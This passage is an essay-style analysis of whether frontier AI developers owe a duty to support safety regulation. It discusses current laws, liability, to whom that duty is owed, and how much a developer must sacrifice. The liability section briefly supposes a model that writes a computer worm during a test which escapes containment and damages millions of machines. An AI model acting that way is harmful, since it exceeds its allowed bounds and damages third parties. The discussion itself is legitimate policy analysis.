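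One can then argue that the risk of harm is also an injustice. A developer decides how much danger to accept, including the danger that people who have not agreed to it will die, and competition gives it a reason to accept more. Those people have no say in the decision, nobody acting for them can stop it beforehand, and no later payment can make up for their deaths. The developer is therefore treating other people's lives as something it may gamble with for its own purposes. They have a complaint even if nobody is hurt, just as we have a complaint about a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone.

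Even if one release poses too small a risk to any one person to wrong her, the risks from many releases add up. Suppose a release has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills one million of a country's 300 million people. Each person's risk of dying is 1 in 30 million, and people ignore risks of that size every day. But if developers make 1,000 such releases, each person's risk rises to about 1 in 30,000, and the chance of at least one disaster is about 1 percent. Each company could truthfully say that its release added almost nothing. Someone has to keep track of the total risk and decide how much is acceptable, and no developer has the authority to do that for everyone.

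A better reply is that the public already has a say through its elected governments, which have chosen not to intervene. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes President Trump as leading the opposition to the developers' calls for oversight. Trump won an election, and a company that dislikes his judgment has no right to overrule it. But the article also describes a Congress that often fails to act even when members of both parties think it should. Senator Rick Scott asked whether anyone expected it to deal with AI when it hadn't passed a budget. Congress's inaction therefore doesn't show that it has judged the risk acceptable. Legislators also depend on developers for much of what they know about the danger, and people in other countries have no vote in American elections. The reply would be much stronger if Congress had examined the evidence and rejected a bill on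 its merits.

If AI leads to new medicines, people who never use a chatbot may live longer because of it, and a patient who is dying now has reason to want developers to hurry. On Hansson's view, these benefits could help to justify some of the risk. They would not justify all of it, because racing should be compared with developing the same technology more carefully, rather than with having no AI. If greater care would delay a cure by three months and prevent a serious danger, most people might prefer the delay, though some patients would not. Public rules are a way to settle that disagreement. A developer that settles it alone is choosing between other people's lives when it has a financial interest in the decision.

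This argument applies to only some complaints about competition in AI. If developers release unreliable products to paying customers who can easily switch, the result may be inefficient without being unjust. Job losses raise questions of justice too, but they need a different argument, because workers don't have a right to their current jobs in the way they have a right to their lives.

### What the law already requires

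ABC News reported in September 2026 that the US Congress had refrained from imposing rules on AI, and Lotz wrote at the end of November that the states had led regulation so far. Developers were still subject to some rules. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in Europe, with extra duties for the most capable. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were written specifically for frontier developers.

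| Law | Position in December 2026 | Main duties | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies to new models; the European Commission has had power to fine developers since August 2026 | Test the most capable models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents | How much remaining risk is acceptable; some models used only inside a company |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | How strict the framework must be |
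| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | How strict the protocols must be |

The EU law is the strongest of the three. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue and order it to withdraw a model from the European market, so a company that sells its best models in Europe is already regulated. But the law does not set a level of danger at which training must stop, and a developer could keep a risky model out of Europe while using it elsewhere. If the developer used the model only to help its own researchers, as developers increasingly do, the law might not apply.

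California's law makes a company's own promises enforceable, since a large developer that departs from its published framework can face a penalty. But the company writes the framework. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for the California law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect giving the state one document and using another itself. The penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation. Since the law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue is above $500 million, one violation costs at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. In the two-developer example, a penalty changes behavior only if it exceeds what a developer gains by racing.

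Not every AI law is relevant to competition among AI developers. For instance, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate. It may protect job applicants without affecting how carefully developers train frontier models.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence deals more directly with the developers' conduct. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development". The accord is voluntary, so no court can enforce it, and it doesn't cover developers that never signed. InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed it but argued that a single company backing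 away from its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

Whether the accord is enough depends on which problem the developers face. Honest reports from outside auditors could solve an assurance problem but not an isolation problem, in which a developer would gain by racing even if it knew its rival was careful. Anthropic withdrew its public pledge when keeping it looked too burdensome, which is a reason to doubt that promises alone will hold.

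### Whether liability would be enough

Some people think courts can do the work of regulators. Tort law lets people sue those who carelessly harmed them, and it already applies to AI developers. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a model that writes a computer worm during a test. The worm escapes and damages millions of machines, and the developer may be liable for failing to contain it. They note that a court can judge each case on its facts without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and that an industry would have more trouble winning over many courts than one regulator.

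In theory, liability could end the race in the two-developer example. Suppose a careful developer causes outsiders an expected loss of 0.5, a racing one causes an expected loss of 5, and each pays for the loss it causes. Against a careful rival, a developer then gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 from care and 4 − 5 = −1 from racing. Against a racing rival, it gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 from care and 2 − 5 = −3 from racing. Care is better whatever the rival does, and no official has to decide what care involves. Someone who expects courts to work like this can reasonably conclude that no institution is missing.

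But victims would have to recover enough of their losses. If they recover only a share *s* on average, racing costs a developer 4.5*s* units more than care but still earns it 1 unit more, so care is better only when *s* is above two-ninths, or about 22 percent. Van der Merwe and colleagues give several reasons why the share may be low. Someone whose bank password is stolen with the help of AI may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Courts sometimes limit liability for enormous harms, and a lawsuit can take years. A company also cannot pay more than it has, so one with $1 trillion could cover only 10 percent of a $10 trillion disaster, well below the roughly 22 percent the example requires.

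The deterrent effect of liability also depends on a company's own estimate of the danger. The developer that most underestimates the risks of its model will worry least about being sued and may be the first to release it. Fear of lawsuits can even discourage a company from investigating risks, because its findings might later help prove it negligent. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that liability should supplement regulation but cannot replace it, and Amodei takes the same view in a passage that thezvi quotes.

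In "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a way around the problem of unpayable damages. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts could award extra damages that reflect the risk of the catastrophe. Developers would then pay for extreme dangers while they still had money. This could raise the share considerably, but courts or legislatures would first have to adopt it. A developer persuaded by Weil would therefore still have a new public rule to campaign for, but it would cover damages instead of testing.

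### Whether rules are premature or competition does more good

Another objection is that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. Researchers disagree about which tests reveal a dangerous model, and a law that requires today's methods could keep companies using them after better ones exist. Even Thezvi, who favors mandatory risk reports, cannot see how to word the requirement to keep an unwilling company from satisfying it with an empty document.

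This is a good objection to detailed technical standards, but a weaker one to rules that would produce the missing knowledge, such as a duty to report accidents or to let outside experts examine a model. Waiting would make sense if the first serious failure were likely to be small. In the article that ABC News carried, Senator Mark Warner said that Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment". Waiting for that moment could mean that Congress makes a rule only after a disaster has killed many people.

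Trump objects that strict rules could slow American companies and let China catch up. If a Chinese developer would take the same risks a few months later, an American law might delay the danger without preventing it. This limits what a national rule about the pace of development can achieve. The objection is weaker against security requirements, because protecting model weights from theft makes it harder for a foreign rival to catch up.

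OpenAI defends competition, arguing that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. Altman has warned separately that one lab could end up with too much power. The benefits of competition are real, and a world with a single careful developer might be worse than one with several less careful ones. But rules and competition can coexist. Carmakers compete while meeting the same brake standards, and AI developers could still compete on price, quality and speed once their models had passed a required test. The danger is that only the richest companies could afford to comply, which would leave the public dependent on two or three of them.

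## Working out whether the duty is owed to rivals, the public or future people

A developer that has a duty to help create missing rules does wrong if it stays silent, but it is not obvious whom it wrongs. Its rivals go without a law that might have let them slow down too. The public goes without protection, and people born later may have to live with the consequences. Who is entitled to complain, and how the developer should make amends, depend on which of these groups it has wronged.

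### What it means to owe a duty to someone

May (2015), in *Directed Duties*, calls a duty directed if an agent owes it to some party and would wrong that party by violating it. Jonker (2020), in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, gives the example of promising Stephanie to help her move house. Someone who makes this promise and then stays at home does wrong and also wrongs Stephanie. Directed duties don't require a promise, since he would wrong her by burning down her house even if she were a stranger. Cutting down a redwood just for fun also seems wrong, but it may not wrong anyone.

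Darwall (2013), in *Bipolar Obligation*, points out that only the person who received a promise can release the promiser, insist that he keep his word, claim an apology if he breaks it, or forgive him. *Why Obligations Can’t Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down* compares this with the law, where victims generally bring their own lawsuits over injuries and broken contracts, while the state prosecutes crimes on behalf of everyone. Similarly, anyone may blame a person who breaks a promise, but only the person he promised may release him beforehand or seek compensation afterwards.

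These powers suggest four tests of whether a developer owes its support for new rules to a particular group: whether the developer's silence wrongs the group, whether members may complain on their own behalf, whether they can waive the duty, and whether the developer owes them a remedy if it fails in that duty.

The tests for who is owed a duty don't always agree. Jonker notes that a promise made to someone who has since died is still owed to him, though he cannot waive it. Someone who agrees to exploitative terms may still have a complaint. People other than the victim may also demand that someone do his duty, especially when the victim is too timid to speak up or doesn't know what is happening.

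Showing that a group would benefit from regulation is also not enough to show that the duty is owed to that group. In *What are Duties?*, Cruft (2026) repeats an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. The British state pays child benefit for the sake of children, but it owes the payments to their parents and wrongs the parents if it withholds the money.

Philosophers disagree about what determines whom a duty is owed to. May examines theories based on control, demand and interest, and finds serious difficulties in all three. *Rights and Demands* explains that some writers think a duty is owed to the person whose interest it serves, and others to the person who can enforce or waive it. Jonker holds that we owe a duty to the person who should receive an apology and redress if we breach it. Since no theory is secure, a group that passes several of these tests has a better claim to be owed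 the duty than one that passes only one.

Rawls says in section 19 that we owe natural duties "to persons generally". This could mean that a developer owes its support for just rules to each person separately, so anyone could complain of being wronged. It could also mean the developer owes it to people as a body. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Second Person Standpoint* describes Darwall's similar idea that people owe some obligations to the moral community. Rawls does not choose between these readings there, but on either one a developer owes the duty to far more people than just its competitors.

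### Rivals

Even if a company can have natural duties, others may not owe such duties to it, because it may still not be a person in Rawls's sense. A rival's engineers and shareholders are persons, but the developer owes them only what it owes everyone else who might be injured.

Rivals might appeal instead to the principle of fairness. Rawls, drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, explains in section 18 that people who limit their own freedom under a joint scheme's rules have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. Suppose the companies that signed the White House accord all benefit from the trust it creates, but one of them hires an auditor who inspects nothing. If the accord is a fair scheme, the signatories that paid for real audits can complain that the company took advantage of their efforts. But they could not complain that it failed to campaign for a law, unless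 the accord also required that.

A company that campaigns alone has an even weaker claim under this principle. Suppose one of the two developers in the original race spends 0.2 units on a campaign and the law passes. It ends up with 2.8, while its rival, which spent nothing, gets 3. This seems unfair, but the campaign was not a scheme with rules that gave the rival a share of the work, and the rival did nothing to accept the benefit. Klosko's version of fairness might support a complaint, because it covers indispensable benefits that people receive without accepting them. The campaigner could perhaps ask the rival to pay half the cost, or 0.1.

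Kant gives rivals a better claim, since he holds that those who cannot avoid affecting one another may insist on living under common laws. A developer willing to accept limits therefore has standing to complain that a reluctant rival has no right to demand restraint while offering no assurance of its own. But Kant also thinks that people who stay outside a legal order do one another no injustice, so it is doubtful that the reluctant rival wrongs the willing one. In any case, American developers already live under common courts.

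The waiver test counts against treating either claim as the whole duty. If developers owed their support for regulation only to one another, they could release one another from it by agreeing to race. In the version of the example where mutual racing gives each of them a payoff of 3.5, they would want to do so, even though outsiders would be worse off. But two companies cannot agree to cancel a duty whose main purpose is to protect other people. Rivals might have a claim they are not permitted to waive, as in Jonker's example of exploitation. The natural explanation for such a ban, though, would be the danger to outsiders, which suggests that developers owe the duty to outsiders.

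### The public at home

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace argues that people can owe duties to strangers without any promise or exchange. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his book *The Moral Nexus* treats all of interpersonal morality as a network of directed duties, each matched by someone's claim. In an excerpt in the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2019), Wallace says these claims link us to any individual whose interests our actions might affect. He expects the objection that a duty to a particular person must rest on some existing relation with her. A developer whose work endangers someone does have a relation with her, even if she has never heard of the company.

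Such a person has a claim that the developer not endanger her unjustly. Lewis (2019), in *The moral nexus, by R. Jay Wallace*, notes that people can express a claim by protesting at the time or by blaming later. Her claim does not by itself require the developer to lobby, because the developer, like Hsieh's mining company, could meet it by making its work safe or ending it. But if the developer keeps racing because it would lose too much by stopping alone, it owes her an effort to get rules that would let it stop.

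A member of the public has a weaker claim against a developer when the danger comes entirely from its rivals. She would benefit from the developer's help, but on Valentini's view she could only ask for it, as the hungry stranger asks for food. Buchanan would say that the developer wrongs her if it could have protected her basic rights without taking on an unreasonable burden. The public therefore passes the first two tests more clearly when a developer helps to create the danger than when it could only help to prevent it.

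Under the waiver test, each person could waive only her own claim. A customer who accepts a chatbot's terms of service cannot accept a risk for her neighbor. If 99 percent of a country's 300 million people agreed to the danger, the other 3 million would still have their claims. Collecting unanimous consent is impossible in practice, so a society needs some body with the authority to decide for everyone. If a legislature examined a bill and rejected it, it would not have waived the dissenters' claims, but the developer would have an answer from a body with that authority. The developer could still argue for a better bill, though critics would find it much harder to accuse the developer of leaving the public without a decision.

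### People in other countries

For an American developer, "the public" includes people outside the United States, because natural duties don't depend on shared institutions. Someone in Dhaka who dies because of a dangerous model has lost as much as someone in Denver would. Citizenship matters more in deciding who should make a law than in deciding whom a developer may endanger.

Waldron allows institutions to serve a limited group, but only if the limit can be justified without treating everyone else as if they did not exist. He is uneasy, for instance, about raising the incomes of the poorest New Zealanders in the name of justice while ignoring people in Bangladesh, most of whom are poorer still. His own justification is that near neighbors must settle their conflicts first. This works well for conflicts over land and water, but less well for a computer worm, which can damage a hospital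 on another continent as easily as a nearby one.

Waldron adds in a note that outsiders may sometimes justly demand to be treated as insiders. He imagines a Bangladeshi who interferes with a local scheme to replace it with a just principle of global redistribution, and he doubts that insiders could object. Someone in Bangladesh could make a similar demand if an American law allowed developers to run tests abroad that were too dangerous to run at home. Americans could not answer her just by saying that Congress had written the law for Americans.

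A developer can owe this duty to foreigners without having to lobby in every capital. A rule on how American companies train models and protect their weights would also reduce the danger to people abroad, just as a brake standard enforced at the factory protects pedestrians in every country that imports the car. By seeking rules of this kind, a developer that lobbies only in Washington may do much of what it owes people elsewhere. It does much less for them if it supports a rule that covers only models sold to Americans. Suppose one bill would prevent 3 units of harm to Americans and 1 to foreigners, while another would prevent 2 to Americans and 5 to foreigners. A developer that owed the duty only to fellow citizens would support the first bill, but one that owed it equally to everyone at risk would prefer the second, because it prevents 7 units of harm in total rather than 4.

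The developer must also not interfere with other countries' just institutions. In the *Rainbow Warrior* case, after New Zealand convicted the French agents, France persuaded the British and American governments to put economic pressure on the country to release them. Waldron counts this as one of the ways French officials undermined New Zealand's justice system. A developer that asked Washington to threaten tariffs against a country until it dropped a just AI law would be doing something similar. A developer that also sells its models in that country is more than an outsider. Waldron says a French company doing business in New Zealand must accept the just rulings of New Zealand's courts, and the same applies to an American company in Europe.

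### Future people and the just savings principle

Rawls discusses duties to later generations in section 44, where he asks how much each generation should save for the next. The parties in the original position do not know which generation they belong to, but they know they are contemporaries. They cannot affect what earlier people saved, so they would have no reason to agree to save anything. Rawls therefore assumes that the parties care at least about their nearer descendants and that they must choose a principle they wish all earlier generations had followed.

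To find a fair rate of saving, the parties imagine themselves as fathers and compare what they would put aside for their sons and grandsons with what they would feel entitled to claim from their own fathers and grandfathers. The rate is lower for a poor society than for a rich one, and it falls to zero once just institutions are secure. After that, each generation need only maintain those institutions and the wealth they depend on.

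Rawls's savings principle covers knowledge, culture and skills as well as money, and he calls it an interpretation of the natural duty to uphold and further just institutions. His comparison between fathers and sons can be applied to AI. Most people would feel entitled to expect that their grandparents had not left a deadly technology without rules when making them would have required little sacrifice, so they should do the same for their own grandchildren. The principle governs societies, not companies, but Rawls says that the less well-off normally save by supporting the right policies, without having to invest themselves. A developer could likewise contribute by supporting a law.

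Future people can't give us anything in return. Rawls mentions the Russian writer Alexander Herzen's complaint that later generations benefit from earlier ones without making the same sacrifices. He answers that nobody can change the fact that benefits pass only from earlier generations to later ones, so only the way institutions deal with that fact can be just or unjust. The lack of reciprocity rules out an obligation under the principle of fairness, since nobody alive now has accepted benefits from people born in 2150, but it doesn't rule out a natural duty, which doesn't depend on an exchange.

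In section 45 Rawls adds that we may not give people's interests less weight merely because they live later, though we may allow for uncertainty about how our actions will affect them. He also holds that a government should normally follow the voters' decision about saving, but that voters who favor themselves may still gravely wrong later generations, and that their decision is more open to question because those generations have no say in it. Today's public therefore cannot waive the claims of future people. If Congress rejected an AI law because most of the danger would come after the voters had died, a developer would still have a reason to campaign for the law.

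### The non-identity problem

It is harder to say that a developer owes anything to particular people in the distant future. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a community that chooses a risky energy policy and buries nuclear waste. Centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people at about age 40. But the policy affected who met whom and when they had children, so none of those people would have existed under the safer policy. If their lives were worth living, the risky policy was not worse for them. Parfit calls this the non-identity problem.

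A law that slowed AI development could change who is born. Someone born in 2200 into a world that AI had damaged could not complain that a developer's failure to lobby for the law had made her worse off, because she would probably never have existed if the developer had lobbied and the law had passed.

This difficulty does not affect everyone we think of as future people. A child who is five in 2026 will be 59 in 2080, and a developer can wrong that child now by exposing her to a danger she will face in middle age. For people who don't yet exist, there are several replies:

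- **It can be worse without being worse for anyone.** Parfit suggests that if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. This is a reason to prefer the safer policy, but it gives no particular person a complaint.
- **A person can be wronged without being worse off.** In "The Non-Identity Problem" (1986), James Woodward gives the example of an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline has still wronged him. Future people might similarly have a right not to be exposed to radiation. Parfit replies that people who are glad to be alive might waive that right if they knew the facts. But someone dying at 40 could be glad to have been born and still refuse to waive it.
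- **A developer may have to justify itself to whoever lives later.** The philosopher Corey Katz considers this reply within contractualism, which judges conduct by whether we can justify it to others. If we must justify it to types of people, such as "someone living with the damage", then we can act wrongly even though the people who live with it would not otherwise exist. Katz notes that this may not be a wrong to any particular person. If we must justify our conduct to each actual individual, contractualism may not be able to condemn it at all.

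Only the second reply clearly preserves a duty to particular future people, and it depends on their having rights against present actions. Rawls's savings principle is closer to the third reply, because it assigns a fair share to the next generation, whoever belongs to it. Either way, a developer has reason to care about lasting damage.

According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his *Future People*, Tim Mulgan argues that theories which don't judge by consequences can't easily explain why it is wrong to make future people suffer gratuitously. He prefers rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow the rules that would have the best results. Darwall points out that rule consequentialists can support rules giving some people claims on others, but they don't think the basic duty to follow those rules is owed to anyone else. If Mulgan is right, a developer may have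 a duty concerning future people without strictly owing it to them.

### Extinction

If AI killed everyone, the people who would have been born later would never exist, so they could not be wronged, complain or receive a remedy. In the non-identity problem, by contrast, there is a future person who might complain. Mulgan also treats it as a fixed point that people have no general obligation to reproduce, which suggests that merely failing to create someone does not wrong her.

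The people alive at the time would still have an ordinary complaint, because the developer would have helped to kill them. But their complaint may leave out much of what is bad about extinction. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He thinks the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the second war also ends human history. If only the claims of the living count, the second war adds only the deaths of the remaining 1 percent, or about 80 million people out of 8 billion.

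The philosopher Samuel Scheffler offers a way to count part of the loss as a loss to the living. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he argues that much of what people value doing depends on their belief that humanity will outlive them. Someone working on a cancer treatment that will take a century would lose much of her reason to continue if she learned that humanity was about to end. This gives living people an interest in the existence of later generations, but it does not make the unborn victims.

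The difference could affect which rule a developer supports. Suppose one rule would reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 1,000, and another would reduce the chance of a disaster that kills 1 billion people by 1 in 100. With 8 billion people alive, the first rule would save 8 million lives on average, and the second would save 10 million. If a developer can have only one rule and counts only present deaths, it should prefer the second. If it also gives much weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent, it should prefer the first, whether or not it owes them anything.

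### A duty to no one in particular

The duty to help create just rules might be like the duty not to cut down redwoods, which people must fulfill but don't owe to anyone. Cruft lists general beneficence as another possible example. Someone who gives to the poor can usually choose whom to help, so no particular poor person can demand his money. Cruft also notes that Wallace and Matthew Kramer argue that every duty of this sort is really owed to somebody.

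A developer that lobbies has less freedom than a charitable donor to choose who benefits, because a safety law protects everyone exposed to the danger at the same time. The developer can still choose which bill to support and when, but that freedom doesn't show that nobody has a claim. A borrower who may repay a loan by check or in cash still owes the money to the lender.

It is also hard for any victim to connect her injury to one company's silence. A campaign that would have raised a law's chance of passing by 10 percentage points would probably not have changed the outcome. She can still complain if the developer's own models endangered her and it made no effort to change that. If the danger came from a rival, the silent developer may have done wrong without wronging her in particular.

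A duty owed to no one in particular can be as strict as one owed to a specific person. Jonker notes that the redwood duty rules out competing reasons just as a promise does. Darwall adds that knowing whom we owe a duty to doesn't settle which duty should take priority when two conflict. If a man has promised to help two people at the same time, he must ask which promise matters more, and neither person has a special right to the answer. A developer with promises to its investors and a duty to the public is in the same position.

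On Valentini's definition, a duty that nobody can claim is not a duty of justice. Cruft shows that a duty can still be owed to someone who has no right to its performance. People owe gratitude to those who help them, for example, but a helper has no right to be thanked, and nobody may force anyone to give thanks. A developer might likewise owe the public its support for a law without the public being entitled to compel that support.

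### What each answer changes for a developer

Living people whom the developer's own work endangers have the strongest claim on it, wherever they live. Rivals have a claim only if they share a fair scheme with the developer or, on Kant's view, need to live under common laws with it. Any duty to help prevent dangers that others create, or harm in the distant future, may be owed to no one in particular. These answers can all be partly true, but they lead to different decisions.

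| The developer owes the duty to | Whose interests guide its choice of rules | To whom it must answer | What it owes after failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Companies that accept limits on themselves | Those companies | Its share of the costs, and compliance from then on |
| Fellow citizens | People at risk in its own country | Those people and their legislature | An explanation and apology to them, and redress for harm it helped to cause |
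| Everyone at risk | People at risk anywhere | Also people abroad and their governments | The same treatment for foreign victims |
| Future people | Those who will inherit lasting damage | People who speak for them now | Repair of whatever would last |
| No one in particular | Anyone the rules would affect | Anyone, with no group having special standing | A renewed effort to establish the rules |

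Suppose a developer says nothing while a testing bill fails, and one of its models later shuts down hospitals in several countries. Its chief executive apologizes to the Senate and promises to support the next bill. This might be a reasonable start if the company owed its support for the bill only to fellow citizens. But if it owed that support to everyone at risk, the patients in other countries were owed an apology too.

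According to Jonker, a person who breaks a duty to someone damages her interests and fails to show proper regard for them. Apologizing to her comes as close as possible to repairing that lack of regard, and only she can accept the apology and forgive him. Neither the Senate nor its rivals can forgive the company on behalf of a patient in Nairobi. The company should tell the hospitals what happened, offer redress to the people its model injured, and support a rule that would protect them as well as Americans.

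If a rival's model had caused the damage, a developer that stayed silent on the bill would not normally owe the patients compensation, but it might still owe them an explanation for its silence. If it owed its support to nobody in particular, any critic would have as much right as the patients to demand that explanation, and the main way to make amends would be to campaign for the next bill.

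## Deciding how much a developer must give up

Campaigning for a law might take only a few days of a developer's lawyers' time. But the developer might also lose a large part of its business if the law passed and customers moved to foreign companies that the law did not cover. Rawls requires people to help create just institutions when they can do so "without too much cost to ourselves", but he doesn't say how much is too much or which losses count.

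The limit must depend on a developer's resources, since $20 million is a small expense for the largest developers and would bankrupt many start-ups. It also depends on what is at stake, because the parties in the original position would accept a heavier burden to prevent a disaster than to get clearer labels on chatbots. A company that readily pays $20 million to influence rules on copyright or electricity can't easily claim that the same amount is too much to spend on a rule that protects people's lives.

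### Money, retaliation, rules and market position

Money is the easiest cost to measure. A company spends it on lobbyists' fees, staff time, research and advertising, and can stop at any time. The cost condition never excuses spending money to oppose a just rule, because the company would save that money by doing nothing.

Political retaliation is harder to estimate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes Anthropic's warning to prospective investors that its views on safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". TuttoTech's *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026) lists what Anthropic had in mind, including investigations, stricter enforcement than its competitors face, and worse treatment over government contracts and staff visas. Business partners might also stop working with it.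 Anthropic still expected to continue its advocacy, so it apparently considered the risk acceptable.

Officials may investigate a developer for reasons other than retaliation. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026, after security incidents at both companies.

Retaliation counts as a cost even when it is wrongful, since a lost contract hurts a company just as much whoever is to blame. But if any threat ended the duty, officials who opposed a just rule could cancel the duty by threatening the rule's supporters. A threatened company should first look for a safer way to help. For example, it could sign a joint statement with four other companies, so that an official who wanted revenge would have to punish all five. If an employee loses her visa in retaliation, she bears most of the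 loss. Her loss is not a cost to the company in Rawls's sense, but the company still has to consider the risk it is imposing on her.

The rules themselves may require a developer to pay for tests and better security and to accept delays. As Rawls words the cost condition, this burden can excuse a developer from campaigning for a just law, but not from obeying it once it passes.

A developer may also lose its market position to rivals that the rules do not cover. OpenAI says that slowing down alone put it at a disadvantage in September 2026. By contrast, a developer that campaigns for a law loses no market position while it campaigns. If the law passes, its domestic rivals have to slow down too, so it loses market position only to companies the law does not cover.

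In October 2026, thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, based on its filing, Anthropic would slow its progress only if the whole industry did. He also reported the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. A law that restricted such work only in the United States could therefore require an American developer to give up a great deal.

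### Whether lost profit counts

Suppose a paint factory saves $1 million a year by dumping waste in a river, which no law forbids. If the factory helps to pass a law against dumping, it loses that $1 million, but it would be odd to call this a sacrifice, since the factory had no right to poison the river. Similarly, in Valentini's food-delivery example, the resources that Jenny's company uses to feed Carl are, morally speaking, already his, so the company isn't giving up anything of its own by feeding him.

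A developer's lost profit should count as a cost only if the developer was entitled to the profit. If it earns an extra $500 million by releasing models before it has tested them well enough to protect the public, losing that money doesn't reduce how much else it must give up to support regulation. Otherwise the most dangerous companies would have the best excuse for opposing regulation, because they would lose the most from it.

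Some of a law's burden still counts. A law that inspectors can enforce will sometimes forbid harmless conduct. For example, it may require 90 days of testing for every large model, including one that 30 days would have shown to be safe. The developer was entitled to what it would have earned in the other 60 days, so losing it is a cost. Investors may also have relied on the old rules in good faith, which is a reason to give companies time to adjust, but not to leave the danger in place.

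Business lost to foreign rivals should similarly be measured against what the developer would have earned if just rules had applied to everyone. If a customer leaves for a foreign company that skips the tests, the loss counts if the developer would have kept her under those rules, but not if it attracted her only by skipping the tests itself.

### Whether those who cause harm must give up more

Someone who smells gas in a neighbor's house should call the gas company, but needn't pay for the repair. The plumber who left the pipe loose has to do much more, even if it costs him a month's income. Rawls's wording fits this difference. He says we must help people in need if we can do so without excessive risk or loss, but he states the duty not to harm others without that qualification.

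The limit on what a developer must give up is therefore higher when its own models endanger people. In the original race, a developer that stops alone loses 1 unit, five times what it would lose by campaigning. A developer that keeps racing can't cite that smaller loss as a reason not to campaign, since it already owes the people it endangers the larger sacrifice of stopping.

Even the threat of bankruptcy may not excuse a developer, because nobody has a right to stay in business by exposing strangers to serious danger. The developer might answer that if it closed, a more reckless company would take its customers and the public would be worse off. This may be true, but it is an argument about public safety, and the developer would have to show that this outcome was likely. A developer that is already careful need only make sacrifices up to the ordinary limit when it campaigns against dangers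 that others create.

### A calculation for a large developer

Suppose a developer with $60 billion in yearly revenue is considering a $20 million campaign for a testing law that would cost it $1 billion a year. The campaign would raise the law's chance of passing from 30 to 32 percent. The expected yearly cost of the law would then rise from $300 million to $320 million, and only the extra $20 million would result from the campaign. With the campaign spending added, the developer's expected cost is $40 million, or less than 0.1 percent of its revenue.

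If foreign rivals not covered by the law would also take $10 billion of the developer's business, the expected cost rises to $240 million, or 0.4 percent of revenue.

| Cost | Full amount | Chance added by the campaign | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | $20 million | Certain | $20 million |
| Complying with the law | $1 billion | 2 percentage points | $20 million |
| Business lost to foreign rivals | $10 billion | 2 percentage points | $200 million |
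| Total | | | $240 million |

Some of these losses may not count as sacrifices. If $700 million of the compliance cost pays for tests that the developer already owed to the people it endangers, only the other $300 million is a sacrifice. If $2 billion of the lost business came from releasing models too early, only the remaining $8 billion counts. The total is then $20 million + $6 million + $160 million, or $186 million.

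These sums cover only one year. If the law and the lost business lasted ten years, the developer's expected cost would be $2.22 billion before any allowance for the delay, but the developer would also have ten years of revenue to pay it from.

An average also doesn't show how bad the worst outcome could be. If the law passed, the developer would lose $11 billion a year, or about 18 percent of its revenue, and a company with large fixed costs might not survive that. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic expected to owe about $3.1 billion a month for computing power under its agreements with SpaceXAI alone. That is about $37 billion a year, more than half of its revenue at the rate it earned in the third quarter of 2026. Still, the developer would face most of the risk of ruin even if it didn't campaign, because the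 campaign in the example raises the chance of the $11 billion loss only from 30 to 32 percent.

The burden also looks lighter as a share of revenue than as a share of profit. thezvi gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for that quarter as 11 percent. At that margin, a developer with $60 billion in revenue would have an operating profit of $6.6 billion, and $240 million would be 3.6 percent of it. But losing $10 billion in sales would reduce profit by less than $10 billion, because the company would no longer have to pay to serve those customers.

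Accounting losses can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a developer look too poor to campaign. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but thezvi explains that most of this loss came from revaluing notes that investors could convert into shares, because the company had become more valuable. He calculates that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in those six months and held $131 billion.

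The table also leaves out retaliation. A 5 percent chance of losing $2 billion in government business would add $100 million to the expected cost, five times the cost of the campaign.

The benefits are also missing. If the law would prevent an expected $50 billion of harm to outsiders each year, a 2-point increase in its chance of passing is worth $1 billion to them, more than four times the developer's cost. The developer may still not have to campaign, because Rawls's limit protects people from large sacrifices even when others would gain more. But it would be strange to look only at the cost, because a company trying only to minimize it would choose the campaign least likely to work. A campaign that raised the law's chance by just 0.2 points would have an expected cost of $42 million instead of $240 million.

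### What developers spend on federal lobbying

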